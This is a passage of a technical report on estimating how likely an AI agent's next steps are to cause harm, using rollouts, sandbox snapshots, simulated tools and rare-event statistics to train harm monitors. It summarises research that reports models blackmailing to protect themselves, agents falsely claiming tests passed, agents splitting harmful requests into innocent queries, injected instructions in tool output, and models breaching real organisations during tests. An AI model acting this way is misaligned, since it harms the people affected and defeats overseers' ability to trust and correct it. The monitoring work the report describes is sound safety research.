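All three teams concentrated their rollouts where harm was likely. Zhao and colleagues began with answers already labelled unsafe or controversial, Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, and Huang and colleagues trained on harmful prompts. This collects harmful outcomes efficiently, which explains why 16 rollouts gave informative labels. It also means that none of these experiments tests the low harm probabilities that most agent steps have.

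If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a guard with StreamGuard's error rates would raise about 47 false alarms for every correct one. XSTest-Response is deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary answers. But even if it were a tenth as high, more than four in five alarms would be false.

Text rollouts are also unusually easy to run and judge. A ProbGuard rollout is at most 512 tokens long, and there is no environment to restore afterwards. The judge can assess all the relevant harm from the finished answer, whereas in the database run it has to check whether the data survived.

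## The cost and results of running continuations in agent environments

Continuing an agent's run takes far more time and computing resources than continuing a chat answer, because each rollout needs its own restored copy of the environment and has to wait for the agent's tools. The published agent studies all use shortcuts to reduce this work, and those shortcuts affect what their labels mean.

### What it costs to label every step

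Suppose a run has $T$ steps and every rollout also ends at step $T$. A rollout from step $t$ then takes $T-t$ further steps, and $K$ rollouts from every prefix take

$$K\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(T-t) = \frac{K\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

For 30 steps and $K = 16$, this comes to 6,960 further steps, or 232 times the length of the original run. The total grows with the square of the run's length, so a run of 100 steps needs 79,200 further steps, or 792 times its original length.

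The 6,960 steps belong to 464 separate rollouts, each of which needs a fresh copy of the environment and a verdict. If every step takes ten seconds, including the tool's reply, labelling one run uses about 19 hours of machine time. Running all the rollouts in parallel cuts the wait to about five minutes, but the total machine time stays the same, and parallel running may be impossible with a service that limits how often an account can call it. A model judge adds to the cost. If each step adds 500 tokens to the transcript, a finished run is 15,000 tokens long, and the judge has to read about 7 million tokens to give 464 verdicts.

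Rollouts can end at different steps. *AgentPro* (Deng, Fan et al., 2025) shows three continuations of a household task from its third action. Two succeed, at actions 12 and 18, while the third is still making no progress at action 50. Without a step limit, agents that make no progress can therefore use up much of the budget.

For rare harms, it is more useful to count the steps needed to produce one harmful rollout. If the average risk is 0.001, the 464 rollouts contain about 0.46 harmful ones, or one per 15,000 steps. Fresh runs from the start of the task need 30,000 steps per harmful run, and copying each run's verdict to all its steps labels them without further sampling. Restarting from the middle of ordinary runs therefore only halves the number of steps needed. Restarting at dangerous prefixes reduces it much more. From step 3 of the database run, where deletion is about three steps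 away and five of eight rollouts end in data loss, producing one harmful rollout takes about five steps of sampling.

### Cheaper ways to label a run

The table compares several ways to label a 30-step run, with 16 rollouts per labelled step except in the last row.

| Method | Further steps | Multiple of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, rollouts run to the end | 6,960 | 232 |
| Every step, rollouts stop after five steps | 2,160 | 72 |
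| Every fifth step, rollouts run to the end | 1,200 | 40 |
| Binary search for the step where risk crosses a threshold | 480 to 1,952 | 16 to 65 |
| One random step, one rollout | 15 on average | 0.5 |

Labelling only every fifth step has the smallest drawback when the aim is to train a harm model, because the model can learn from other runs what the skipped steps look like. It works less well for finding the decision that made a particular run dangerous, but one can then label the skipped steps wherever two neighbouring labels differ a lot.

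A short horizon changes the quantity itself. The label becomes the chance of harm within five steps, so the method misses slow harms. With a horizon of two steps, step 3 of the database run would get a label of zero, because the deletion comes three steps later. (Temporal-difference learning fills in the missing part with a learned estimate of the remaining risk.)

Binary search tests few steps, but it requires a run that ended in harm, and most runs end safely. Suppose the agent settles on deletion at step 3, asks the user for permission, and drops the plan when the user says no. The risk rises to 0.625 and then falls back to nearly zero. Because the risk is below the threshold at both ends of the run, the search can't be applied and step 3 is never tested. A harm model would learn nothing from this near miss, although it contains the same dangerous decision as the run that destroyed the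 database.

A rollout can also stop as soon as its verdict is certain, such as when the production volume and its backups are gone. This saves little when harm is rare, because a rollout can't be judged harmless until it ends. Stopping sampling from a prefix after the first harmful rollout also saves work, but it biases the soft label upward. If $h = 0.5$, the average label rises to 0.69, because half the prefixes get a label of 1 after a single rollout. Treating each verdict as its own training example, instead of averaging by prefix, removes the bias.

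The option in the last row of the table may be the most efficient if pooling across prefixes works, because it gives one unbiased verdict using half the resources of a new run. Nobody appears to have tested this trade-off on agent harms.

### Restoring the environment

To return a command-line agent to an earlier step, one can either save a snapshot of the machine after each step and restore the right one, or start a fresh machine and rerun the recorded commands up to that step.

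In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) reran the commands because saving a snapshot at every step would take too much storage. They kept a prefix only if every command gave exactly the same output as before. Of 640 prefixes, 219 (34%) passed. Tian and colleagues explain that output can vary with the time, randomness or network conditions.

For harm labels, losing the other two thirds of the prefixes would be worse than losing a random two thirds, because steps that use the network are more likely both to fail the check and to affect someone else's system. Estimating the agent's average risk from the surviving prefixes would probably give too low a figure.

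Snapshots avoid this selection, and they have become fast. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured several systems on software repair tasks. E2B, an existing sandbox service they hosted themselves, took 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore it. Copying the files back and rerunning the earlier actions took 14.2 seconds per restore. Their own system, DeltaBox, stores only what changed since the last save, and takes 0.011 seconds to save and 0.002 seconds to restore. At these speeds, the 464 restores for a 30-step run would take about three minutes with E2B, 1.8 hours with copying and rerunning, and less than a second with DeltaBox.

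For an agent that works inside one machine, restoring the environment need not take up most of the time. Dong and colleagues report that state management took 39% to 51% of the total time in the older systems, but their workload was a tree search that saves the state after almost every action. A plain rollout restores the state once and then continues for 15 steps on average.

The snapshot has to include running programs as well as files. If a rollback restores only the files, a program that is still running keeps contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. Relaunching the program from saved files is slow for tools that hold long sessions, such as chip-design software, and *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) notes that agents then either explore fewer alternatives or use a lot of time and memory.

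### Tools simulated by a language model

Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email or reverse a payment on another company's server. Rollouts that use tools with such outside effects need a substitute for them, such as a language model that writes the tools' replies. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early example, ToolEmu. In *StepGuard* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 writes both the agent's steps and most of the tool replies. Predictable tools, such as calculators and search, use fixed templates.

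With simulation, only text has to be restored, but the label then measures risk in the simulated world. Suppose that at step 3 of the database run the real system lists two volumes with confusing names, and $h = 0.625$. In 60% of rollouts, the simulator generates names that make the production volume obvious, and the agent always spares it. If the risk is unchanged in the other 40%, the label converges to $0.4 \times 0.625 = 0.25$, and running more rollouts does not correct the error.

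Errors can also accumulate. If the simulator makes a consequential mistake in 2% of its replies, 26% of 15-step rollouts contain at least one. For example, the simulator might still return customer records after the agent deletes the database, and a judge that checks whether the data survived would then mark the run harmless. Using one model as both the agent and the simulator may worsen the problem, since the simulator could give the replies that the agent's plan assumed.

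For these reasons, it seems better to use real software wherever a snapshot can restore it and to simulate only outside services. One can check the simulator by giving it the calls from recorded runs and comparing its replies with the real ones. Small differences in wording are harmless, but a reply that would lead the agent to a different decision introduces an error into the label.

### Containing harmful rollouts

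Rollouts for harm labels repeatedly restart an agent from moments when it is close to doing damage. Labelling 1,000 runs with 464 rollouts each takes 464,000 rollouts, and if an action reaches a real system in one of every 10,000, that is about 46 incidents. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models put a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package index, and it ran on 15 systems. Rollout machines therefore need to block outside connections by default and hold only fake credentials. But an agent that can't connect to anything may give up early, which lowers the label, so the sandbox also needs convincing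 replacements for the services it cuts off.

### Rollout labels for task success

Two studies have trained step-level reward models for agents on sampled outcomes, and both label success at the task.

AgentPRM, the method in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), labels actions without restoring environments. It runs the agent many times from the start of each task and groups runs that share the same history and next action. The label for that action is the average final reward of those runs, with later rewards discounted. AgentPRM then trains a model to predict these soft labels, trains the agent using the model's scores, and repeats the cycle.

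The test was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. Three cycles of 10,000 runs each raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. Sampling 16 candidates at each turn and taking the highest-scoring one raised it to 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model that had no training on the game, reached 76.1%.

These labels are noisier than the term "rollouts" suggests. ALFWorld has 3,257 training games, so 10,000 runs give about three per game if spread evenly. Few labels can average more than three outcomes, and an action that only one run took gets that run's result, which is a copied label with $K = 1$. These labels still trained a useful model, which is some evidence for pooling.

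The small dataset caused problems. In one experiment, Choudhury kept training the agent against a reward model built from 10,000 runs, and actual success fell from 82% to 70% while the predicted reward kept rising. He also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose too.

AgentPRM could label harm without snapshots if a harm judge replaced the game's reward. But at a harm rate of 0.001, 10,000 runs would produce only about ten harmful outcomes, compared with about 6,500 successes at a starting success rate of 65%.

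Deng and colleagues do continue from intermediate steps. Their published algorithm takes one run, samples up to three continuations from each step, and labels the step positive as soon as one succeeds. This is the "at least one" rule from Math-Shepherd, applied to agents. They describe the method as Monte Carlo tree search, but it is simpler than the technique of that name from game-playing programs, which builds a tree of possible moves and spends more samples on promising branches.

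A reward model trained on these labels then picked the best of four runs per task, and the agent trained on those runs. After five rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent solved 40.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 34.1% for the best alternative method. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it reached 52.7%, compared with 40.7%.

*AgentPro* is also one of the few agent studies that varied the number of continuations per step. Accuracy on the HotpotQA question set was 32% with one continuation, 39% with three, 41% with five, and 42% with seven or nine. The test had only 100 questions, so each figure has a standard error of nearly five points, and the gains beyond three continuations could be noise. Three continuations would still be far too few to estimate the probability of rare harms.

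### Restarting runs to correct or explain a mistake

*MiRL* comes closer to producing harm labels, although it wasn't built for that. Each of its 219 restored prefixes ends just before the agent makes a mistake, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them. During training, *MiRL* samples 16 continuations from a prefix, and a model judge reads the first five steps of each to check whether the agent repeats the mistake. A continuation receives a reward only if it avoids the mistake and completes the task.

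The share of the 16 continuations that repeat the mistake would be a soft label with a five-step horizon. Tian and colleagues use each verdict directly as part of the reward and don't train a model to predict the share. They rely on another model to find the mistakes, so a step like step 3 of the database run would enter the data only if that model flagged it as a mistake. Most of the mistakes are poor work, such as commands that don't run, and may do no damage.

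After training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen agent repeated the measured mistakes 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on the judge, when restarted from prefixes held out from training. It also scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 47.4% for a version of the same base model trained on far more environments.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) restarts runs to find which action caused a failure. It restores the state before an action, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agent continue. As a control, it also replays the original action and samples new continuations from there, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed.

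In this report's terms, the control is a rollout label for success, because it measures the success rate from the prefix that ends in the original action. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of choosing one action over the other, which is more specific than the change $\Delta_t$ from the previous prefix. For step 3 of the database run, one could replace the decision to delete a volume with a question to the user and compare how often each leads to data loss. *ReplayRCA* makes this kind of comparison only for task failure, in a deterministic environment where replaying the recorded actions reproduces every observation.

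### Searching for unsafe runs

When harm is rare, most randomly sampled runs are harmless, so BOA, the program in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, searches for the harmful ones. It extends the agent's output four tokens at a time and scores each partial output with five rollouts of 100 tokens. It first covers many different openings, then concentrates on the branches that look most dangerous. When a branch completes a tool call, the environment executes it and the search continues from the response. The search is limited to ten minutes per prompt.

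The tests used four models and 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of risky agent tasks, although the paper's quotas of six prompts from each of eight risk categories add up to only 48. The average safety score was 0.53 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1 70B. On prompts where all four models had looked safe when they always picked the most likely token, Llama-3.1 70B scored only 0.88. The scores also differed between defences. On seven attacks that hid instructions in tool output, a specific warning raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 0.40 to 0.83, while a general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33.

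BOA's scores would need changes before they could serve as harm labels. According to the paper, a single turn often runs to hundreds of tokens, which means many 100-token rollouts must end before the agent's next tool call has any effect. The experiments section also describes the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labels safe. If that fraction isn't weighted by probability, a search that targets unsafe runs will overstate the agent's risk.

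The reported running time is moderate, at 122 to 358 seconds per prompt, but the token counts are puzzling. Llama-3.1 70B generated an average of 1,100 tokens per prompt. Five full rollouts take 500 tokens, so 1,100 would be enough to score only about two partial outputs. Either the count leaves out the rollouts or the search barely started for this model. The only comparison is with a single run per prompt, and ordinary sampling for the same two to six minutes might have found many of the same unsafe runs.

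*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used tree search to label risky steps and then trained an agent on the result. Its agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents, and the risk is that an agent will split a harmful request into innocent-looking queries and assemble the answer. The search runs 48 simulations for each harmful request. A judge scores the final answers from 0 to 1, and each step receives the average score of the simulations that passed through it. In a run that ends in a harmful answer, the first step with an average of at least 0.7 counts as the start of the risk. On the database run, this rule would skip step 3, at 0.625, and choose step 4, at 0.75.

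To reduce the number of rollouts, a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reads each unfinished run and estimates how promising it is as an attack. These estimates mainly steer the search. The algorithm still completes a run in every simulation, although Shen and colleagues write that the estimates replace rollouts. Using them cut the labelling time by about a third, from 23.82 to 15.74 GPU hours, but these hours may not include DeepSeek's own computation. The search also stops a rollout at any standard refusal phrase. This check takes little computation, but it treats an agent as safe even if it would have carried on after refusing.

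The model's estimates are a rough substitute for outcomes. DeepSeek agreed with another model on 75% of 208 unfinished runs about whether the risk was above the threshold, and with human experts on 85% of 48 runs. Neither test compared the estimates with how often the runs ended in harm, which rollouts could have measured.

Shen and colleagues used the risky steps to build pairs of actions, one unsafe and one safer, and trained the agent to prefer the safer one. The share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent fell from 52.1% to 18.0%, but only to 28.1% when undirected rollouts replaced the guided search. So the guided search found more useful training examples, but its averages aren't the agent's harm probabilities. The search favours branches where the attack is succeeding, which pushes the averages above the agent's own risk and towards the worst plausible continuation.

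Repeating whole runs avoids this bias. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet worked through each scenario 5 to 10 times in a simulated sandbox, which gave 357 runs and 2,947 steps. Fixed rules about tools and files labeled 85% of the steps, and a model judge labeled the other 15%. These labels describe the safety state at each step, but labeling each step with its run's final outcome would have given forecasts from the same data.

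### Resampling an agent's reasoning

One step can contain pages of reasoning, and the dangerous decision may come in a single sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied individual sentences of reasoning in a test scenario where a model may blackmail someone to protect itself. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 passages of reasoning that had led to blackmail, sampled 100 continuations for each sentence, and had a model judge classify the outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

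Sampling 100 continuations per sentence gives a standard error of at most 0.05 for a single probability and 0.07 for a change in probability. This precision is practical because the whole rollout is text. Even so, 20 passages of 50 sentences each need 100,000 continuations per model, and the same number of tool-using runs would be a large computing project.

In Macar and colleagues' first results, no kind of sentence stood out as especially influential, because a model often regenerates a removed idea a few sentences later. So they also measured influence using only the continuations where the idea never returned. In those, sentences that formed a plan had the most influence on the outcome, while statements about self-preservation had almost none.

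The same comparison could help when an agent's habits make the risk high from the start, so no single step raises it much. Comparing the agent's runs with and without the plan to delete a volume would show how much the plan matters, but this requires more rollouts because many have to be discarded.

A second experiment in *Thought Branches* is closer to a practical labelling scheme. A model decided whether to interview a job applicant, and the team generated 500 passages of reasoning for each version of the application. They sampled one continuation from each sentence, grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters, and averaged the change in the decision within each cluster. For example, describing the applicant as overqualified reliably made a rejection more likely. This form of pooling, with $K = 1$, worked for a decision that went each way about half the time.

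Macar and colleagues wanted to explain the models' decisions and did not train a monitor on the outcomes. A harm model trained on their blackmail passages alone would overestimate the risk, because the team kept only passages that had ended in blackmail.

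## Experiments on estimating rare model behaviour

Choosing riskier prefixes produces more harmful rollouts, but it does not steer the continuations that follow. Two older statistical techniques, importance sampling and multilevel splitting, steer the continuations towards the rare event and then correct the estimate for the steering. Researchers have recently tried both on language models, though mostly on small models and artificial events.

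### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a second policy, called the proposal, which causes harm more often than the target does. Suppose a careful agent has $h = 0.0001$ after step 2 of the database run, and the proposal makes every harmful continuation exactly 100 times more likely.

1. Sample 1,000 rollouts from the proposal. About ten end in data loss, whereas 1,000 rollouts from the target would usually contain none.
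2. Give each harmful rollout a weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal, which is 1/100 here.
3. Add up the weights and divide by the number of rollouts: $10 \times 0.01 / 1{,}000 = 0.0001$.

The estimate has a standard error of about 31% of $h$. Plain sampling needs 100,000 rollouts for the same precision. The weights are the same likelihood ratios used to adapt old rollouts to a changed agent, but here the two policies differ deliberately.

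A real proposal won't amplify all harmful continuations equally. Suppose half of the risk comes from the agent finding a powerful token, and the other half from it confusing two volume names. The proposal makes the token route 200 times likelier and the confusion 50 times rarer. In 1,000 rollouts we would again see about ten harms, all through the token, each with a weight of 1/200. The estimate would be 0.00005, half the true value, with no sign of the error in the data. About once in 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, a rollout includes the volume confusion. Its weight of 50 pushes the estimate above 0.05, or 500 times the true risk. These rare overestimates make the average over all repetitions correct, even though hardly any single estimate is close to the true risk.

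*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates these effects in a formula. If $r$ is the share of the proposal's rollouts that end in harm, the relative variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{h})}{h^2} = \frac{1}{K}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

where $D$ (a chi-square divergence) measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different harmful runs. With equal amplification $D$ is zero. In the example with two routes it is about 2,500, which makes the variance 25 times that of plain sampling, even though the proposal produces 100 times as many harms. We can't reliably estimate $D$ from the rollouts either, since the runs that contribute most to it are the ones the proposal rarely generates.

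A standard precaution is to draw half of the rollouts from the target and compute the weights for the mixture, so that no weight can exceed 2. In the example, this reduces the variance only to roughly that of plain sampling, so importance sampling offers little advantage.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the agent unchanged and restarts it from runs that have already moved closer to harm. Suppose data loss requires the careful agent to decide to delete, find a token, pick the production volume and delete it without asking. If each of these events happens in a tenth of the runs that reached the previous one, then $h = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$.

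1. Run 1,000 rollouts from the starting prefix. About 100 decide on deletion. Discard the others.
2. Restart ten times from each of the 100 points where the agent made that decision. About 100 of these 1,000 rollouts find a token.
3. Restart from those 100 points in the same way. About 100 rollouts pick the production volume.
4. Restart once more. About 100 rollouts delete it.
5. Multiply the four observed shares.

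This takes 4,000 partial rollouts and has a standard error of about 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 rollouts to achieve the same error. The calculation assumes all runs at a given stage are equally likely to reach the next one. If a few of them account for most of the risk, the final 100 harmful runs may descend from only two or three ancestors, and the error is larger.

Splitting samples every continuation from the target, so it needs no token probabilities and also works with models whose providers don't reveal them. But it needs a snapshot of the environment at every restart.

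The method's weak point is the score that decides which runs are close to harm. Suppose half of the risk comes from a cleanup script that deletes the database without the agent ever planning a deletion. The stages don't help find this route, so it has to appear among the first 1,000 rollouts, which happens only 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the estimate is about half the true risk. Like importance sampling, the method is unbiased but usually misses the route.

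### Splitting inside small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such methods. A model reads random input and outputs its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often that token is a particular rare one. The randomness therefore comes from the input, whereas in rollouts it comes from sampling the continuation. The reference probabilities come from running each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs.

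*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used this benchmark to test adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets each stage from the scores observed so far. The tests covered transformers with one, two and four layers, eight kinds of input, and 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The score is the gap between the target token's logit (its raw output score) and the highest logit among the other tokens.

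The method splits activations, the vectors of numbers inside the model, instead of text. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from the last layer, keeps the 40% with the best scores, copies them to bring the total back to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current stage's threshold. An event of probability $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 stages. The random moves follow a fitted distribution of activations, so the method estimates the probability under that distribution rather than under the model's real inputs.

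To compare methods, Parulekar and Liu designed a loss with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. In the notation used here it is

$$B(h \mid \hat{h}) = \int_{h}^{\hat{h}} \frac{t-h}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

multiplied by $h^{\alpha-2}$, so that an error by a given factor costs about the same for rare and common events. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero. With $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate 1,000 times too low costs as much as one 1,000 times too high, about 59. With $\alpha = 2$, the low estimate costs about 990 and the high one about 6.

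| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| Recombined activations (QLD) | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Importance sampling (ITGIS) | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling (MHIS) | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

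The two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and returned zero, though Parulekar and Liu don't report the frequency. QLD, also from Wu and Hilton, divides activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It tends to overestimate, which helps it when underestimates are penalized more heavily. That comparison is probably the more relevant one for a harm monitor, and splitting does worse than QLD on it for all three models.

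Even the best average losses are poor. A loss of 17 at $\alpha = 1.5$ is equivalent to being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every token. The error was smaller on most tokens, but a few very bad estimates raised the average. Repeating an estimate did not expose these failures, because the method gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. In tests with five runs per token, differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. Agreement between runs is therefore no evidence of accuracy.

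Much of the error seems to come from the fitted distribution. With the standard settings, one of the estimates for 12 tokens from the hardest kind of input was at least 1,000 times too low. When Parulekar and Liu assumed a normal distribution, which makes extreme activations much rarer, 11 of the 12 estimates were too low by at least that much. When they used heavier tails than the standard setting, none were.

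The reference probabilities are also uncertain. At a probability of $10^{-9}$, 4.3 billion inputs produce about four hits, which gives a relative error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, splitting no longer clearly beat QLD on the symmetric loss. Its advantage was greatest for rare tokens, while QLD did better on the most common ones in the two larger models. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per estimate and three to seven times as long as importance sampling.

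Agent rollouts would avoid the problem with the fitted distribution, because splitting them restarts real runs. They would still depend on the score.

### Rewriting texts and training a proposal

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied complete texts from TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. They asked, for example, how often it writes something very hard to read. Their method cuts a text at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule favours texts with more extreme scores $\phi$, so that over many repetitions the texts follow a tilted distribution:

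$$p_{\lambda}(\tau) \propto e^{-\lambda\phi(\tau)}\,p(\tau)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. Dorman and colleagues combine texts sampled at several values of $\lambda$ and reweight them to recover probabilities under the original model. Each rewrite is a rollout from a random prefix, so the same procedure could in principle run on an agent with snapshots.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* trains the proposal instead. It adjusts a copy of the language model to make the event more likely and penalises the copy for moving too far from the original. The penalty grows when the observed weights become uneven. The events are mostly simple, such as a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens that follows "Once upon a time". The models are GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (2.6 billion).

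Because the events were simple, the team could compute accurate reference values. For each ordinary text, they added up the probability the model gave the target token at every position until the token first appeared, so even texts without the token contributed to the estimate. About a million texts gave a relative error of 0.74% for an event with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$. Counting occurrences would have required over four trillion texts for the same accuracy.

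A similar method could help with harm labels when the harm is a recognisable action. In the database run, we could record how likely the agent was to send the delete request at each step, even in rollouts where it did something else. This only works if the model's probabilities are available, and we would have to add up the probabilities of the many ways of writing the same request.

The paper also tests Dorman and colleagues' method on five token events, with about 1.4 times the computing budget of the trained proposal.

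| Reference probability | Trained proposal | Rewriting texts |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |

Rewriting made the second event only about six times as frequent as in ordinary text, while the trained proposals produced their events in 17% to 62% of texts. The rival method's developers ran this comparison and used the same tilts for every event, so better tuning might have helped. But the zeros show the same danger as before, that sampling runs can pass the usual convergence check without a single hit.

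For ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, in texts of 10 tokens, the trained proposal needed about 350 texts to get within a factor of ten of the reference value 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed 87 million. Including training, which took most of the time, the trained proposal took 230 seconds against 402,000 for plain sampling, or about 1,750 times less. The advantage fell to about 950 times for texts of 50 tokens.

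The method is much less useful for more common or more complicated events. The table shows the results when three words had to appear in a set order within ten tokens. The last column accounts for the compute used in training.

| Reference probability | Texts, plain sampling | Texts, trained proposal | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
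| $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

At a probability of 0.0001, plain sampling took less than half as much compute as training a proposal for the purpose. When the three words could appear in any order, the proposal reduced the compute needed for the rarest event by a factor of only 11, because it had to cover more routes to the event, as it usually would for agent harms.

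Angell and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* studies events closer to real harm. Its proposal distributions are models whose activations have been shifted towards unsafe answers. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful answers with probabilities around 0.0001. The gain is far smaller than for single tokens, but this kind of event and level of risk matter for harm labels.

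### Extrapolation and guaranteed bounds

Another approach is to extrapolate from risks large enough to measure to those that are too small. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast how the risk grows as a deployed model receives many more queries. Dorman and colleagues note that this work used Claude 3 and 3.5, which are far larger than the other models in these experiments.

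Suppose, for example, that one tested prefix in ten has an $h$ above 0.001 and one in 100 has an $h$ above 0.004. If this threshold keeps quadrupling with each further factor of ten in rarity, the forecast is that one prefix in 10,000 has an $h$ above 0.064. The forecast fails if the most dangerous prefixes involve a kind of harm that is absent from the test set. It also can't supply labels, because it doesn't identify which prefixes are dangerous. But it could help check a harm model. If the model never predicts an $h$ above 0.01 on 100,000 prefixes, it is probably underestimating $h$ for some of them.

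None of these estimates comes with a guarantee, and Parulekar and Liu describe theirs as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. Some bounds hold whatever the routes to harm look like, because the model assigns an exact probability to every text. The total probability of the distinct harmful texts found so far is a lower bound on $h$, and 1 minus the total for the harmless ones is an upper bound. But if each token has a probability of about one half, a 50-token text has a probability of about $10^{-15}$. A million harmless texts would then cover less than a billionth of the total probability, and the upper bound would still be practically 1.

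The rule of three also works for the half-and-half mixture, but the bound doubles. Because the mixture might produce each harm only half as often as the target does, 1,000 harmless rollouts rule out an $h$ above 0.6% instead of 0.3%. A proposal whose importance weights have no upper limit gives no comparable bound, however many rollouts it produces.

### From one estimate to thousands of labels

Most of these methods estimate one probability at a time, but training a harm model requires labels for thousands of prefixes. Each proposal distribution in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* took 38,400 texts to train. Training one for each of 10,000 prefixes would take 384 million rollouts, not counting those needed to estimate the probabilities.

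A single proposal for all prefixes, such as a version of the agent trained to be careless, would be more practical. If it made every harm 100 times as likely, the 160,000 rollouts in the pooling example would contain 1,600 harms, each with a weight of 0.01, instead of 16.

As before, the weights become unstable over long runs, and the longest texts in these experiments had only 50 tokens. Using the careless agent for only one or two steps and the target for the rest would keep most of the ratios at exactly 1, but it would miss harms that need several careless steps in a row.

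Splitting fits the labelling task better because it produces labels as it runs. In the four-stage example, about 100 prefixes at each of the three intermediate stages receive ten continuations each. Calculating backwards from the last stage gives these prefixes average harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. One search therefore produces about 300 labelled prefixes at levels of risk that plain rollouts rarely reach. A tenth of the last batch ends in harm, so anyone who trained on the final runs without this calculation would greatly overestimate the risk.

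The best score for ranking partial runs turns out to be $h$ itself. If all the runs at a stage have the same chance of ending in harm, it doesn't matter which of them we copy, and the error is as small as splitting allows. For importance sampling, the ideal proposal multiplies the probability of each step $a$ by the factor by which that step changes the risk:

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid c) = \pi(a \mid c)\,\frac{h(c,a)}{h(c)}$$

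where $c$ is everything the agent has seen so far. In the original database run, step 3 raises $h$ from 0.125 to 0.625, so the ideal proposal would take that step five times as often as the agent does. If the tools' replies are predictable, every rollout from this proposal ends in harm and has a weight equal to the $h$ of the starting prefix. One rollout would give the exact answer.

This is circular, because anyone who knew $h$ for every prefix would have nothing left to estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* makes this objection and adds that learning such a score from ordinary rollouts is itself a rare-event problem. The paper therefore guides its search with simpler signals, such as the probability of a delete command, which may be necessary for the harm but not sufficient.

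A rough harm model might be good enough to start with. One could train it on prefixes where harm is common, use its predictions as the score for splitting, and retrain it on the harmful runs that the search finds. Errors in the score make splitting noisier but don't bias its estimates, so the labels can be more accurate than the model that guided the search.

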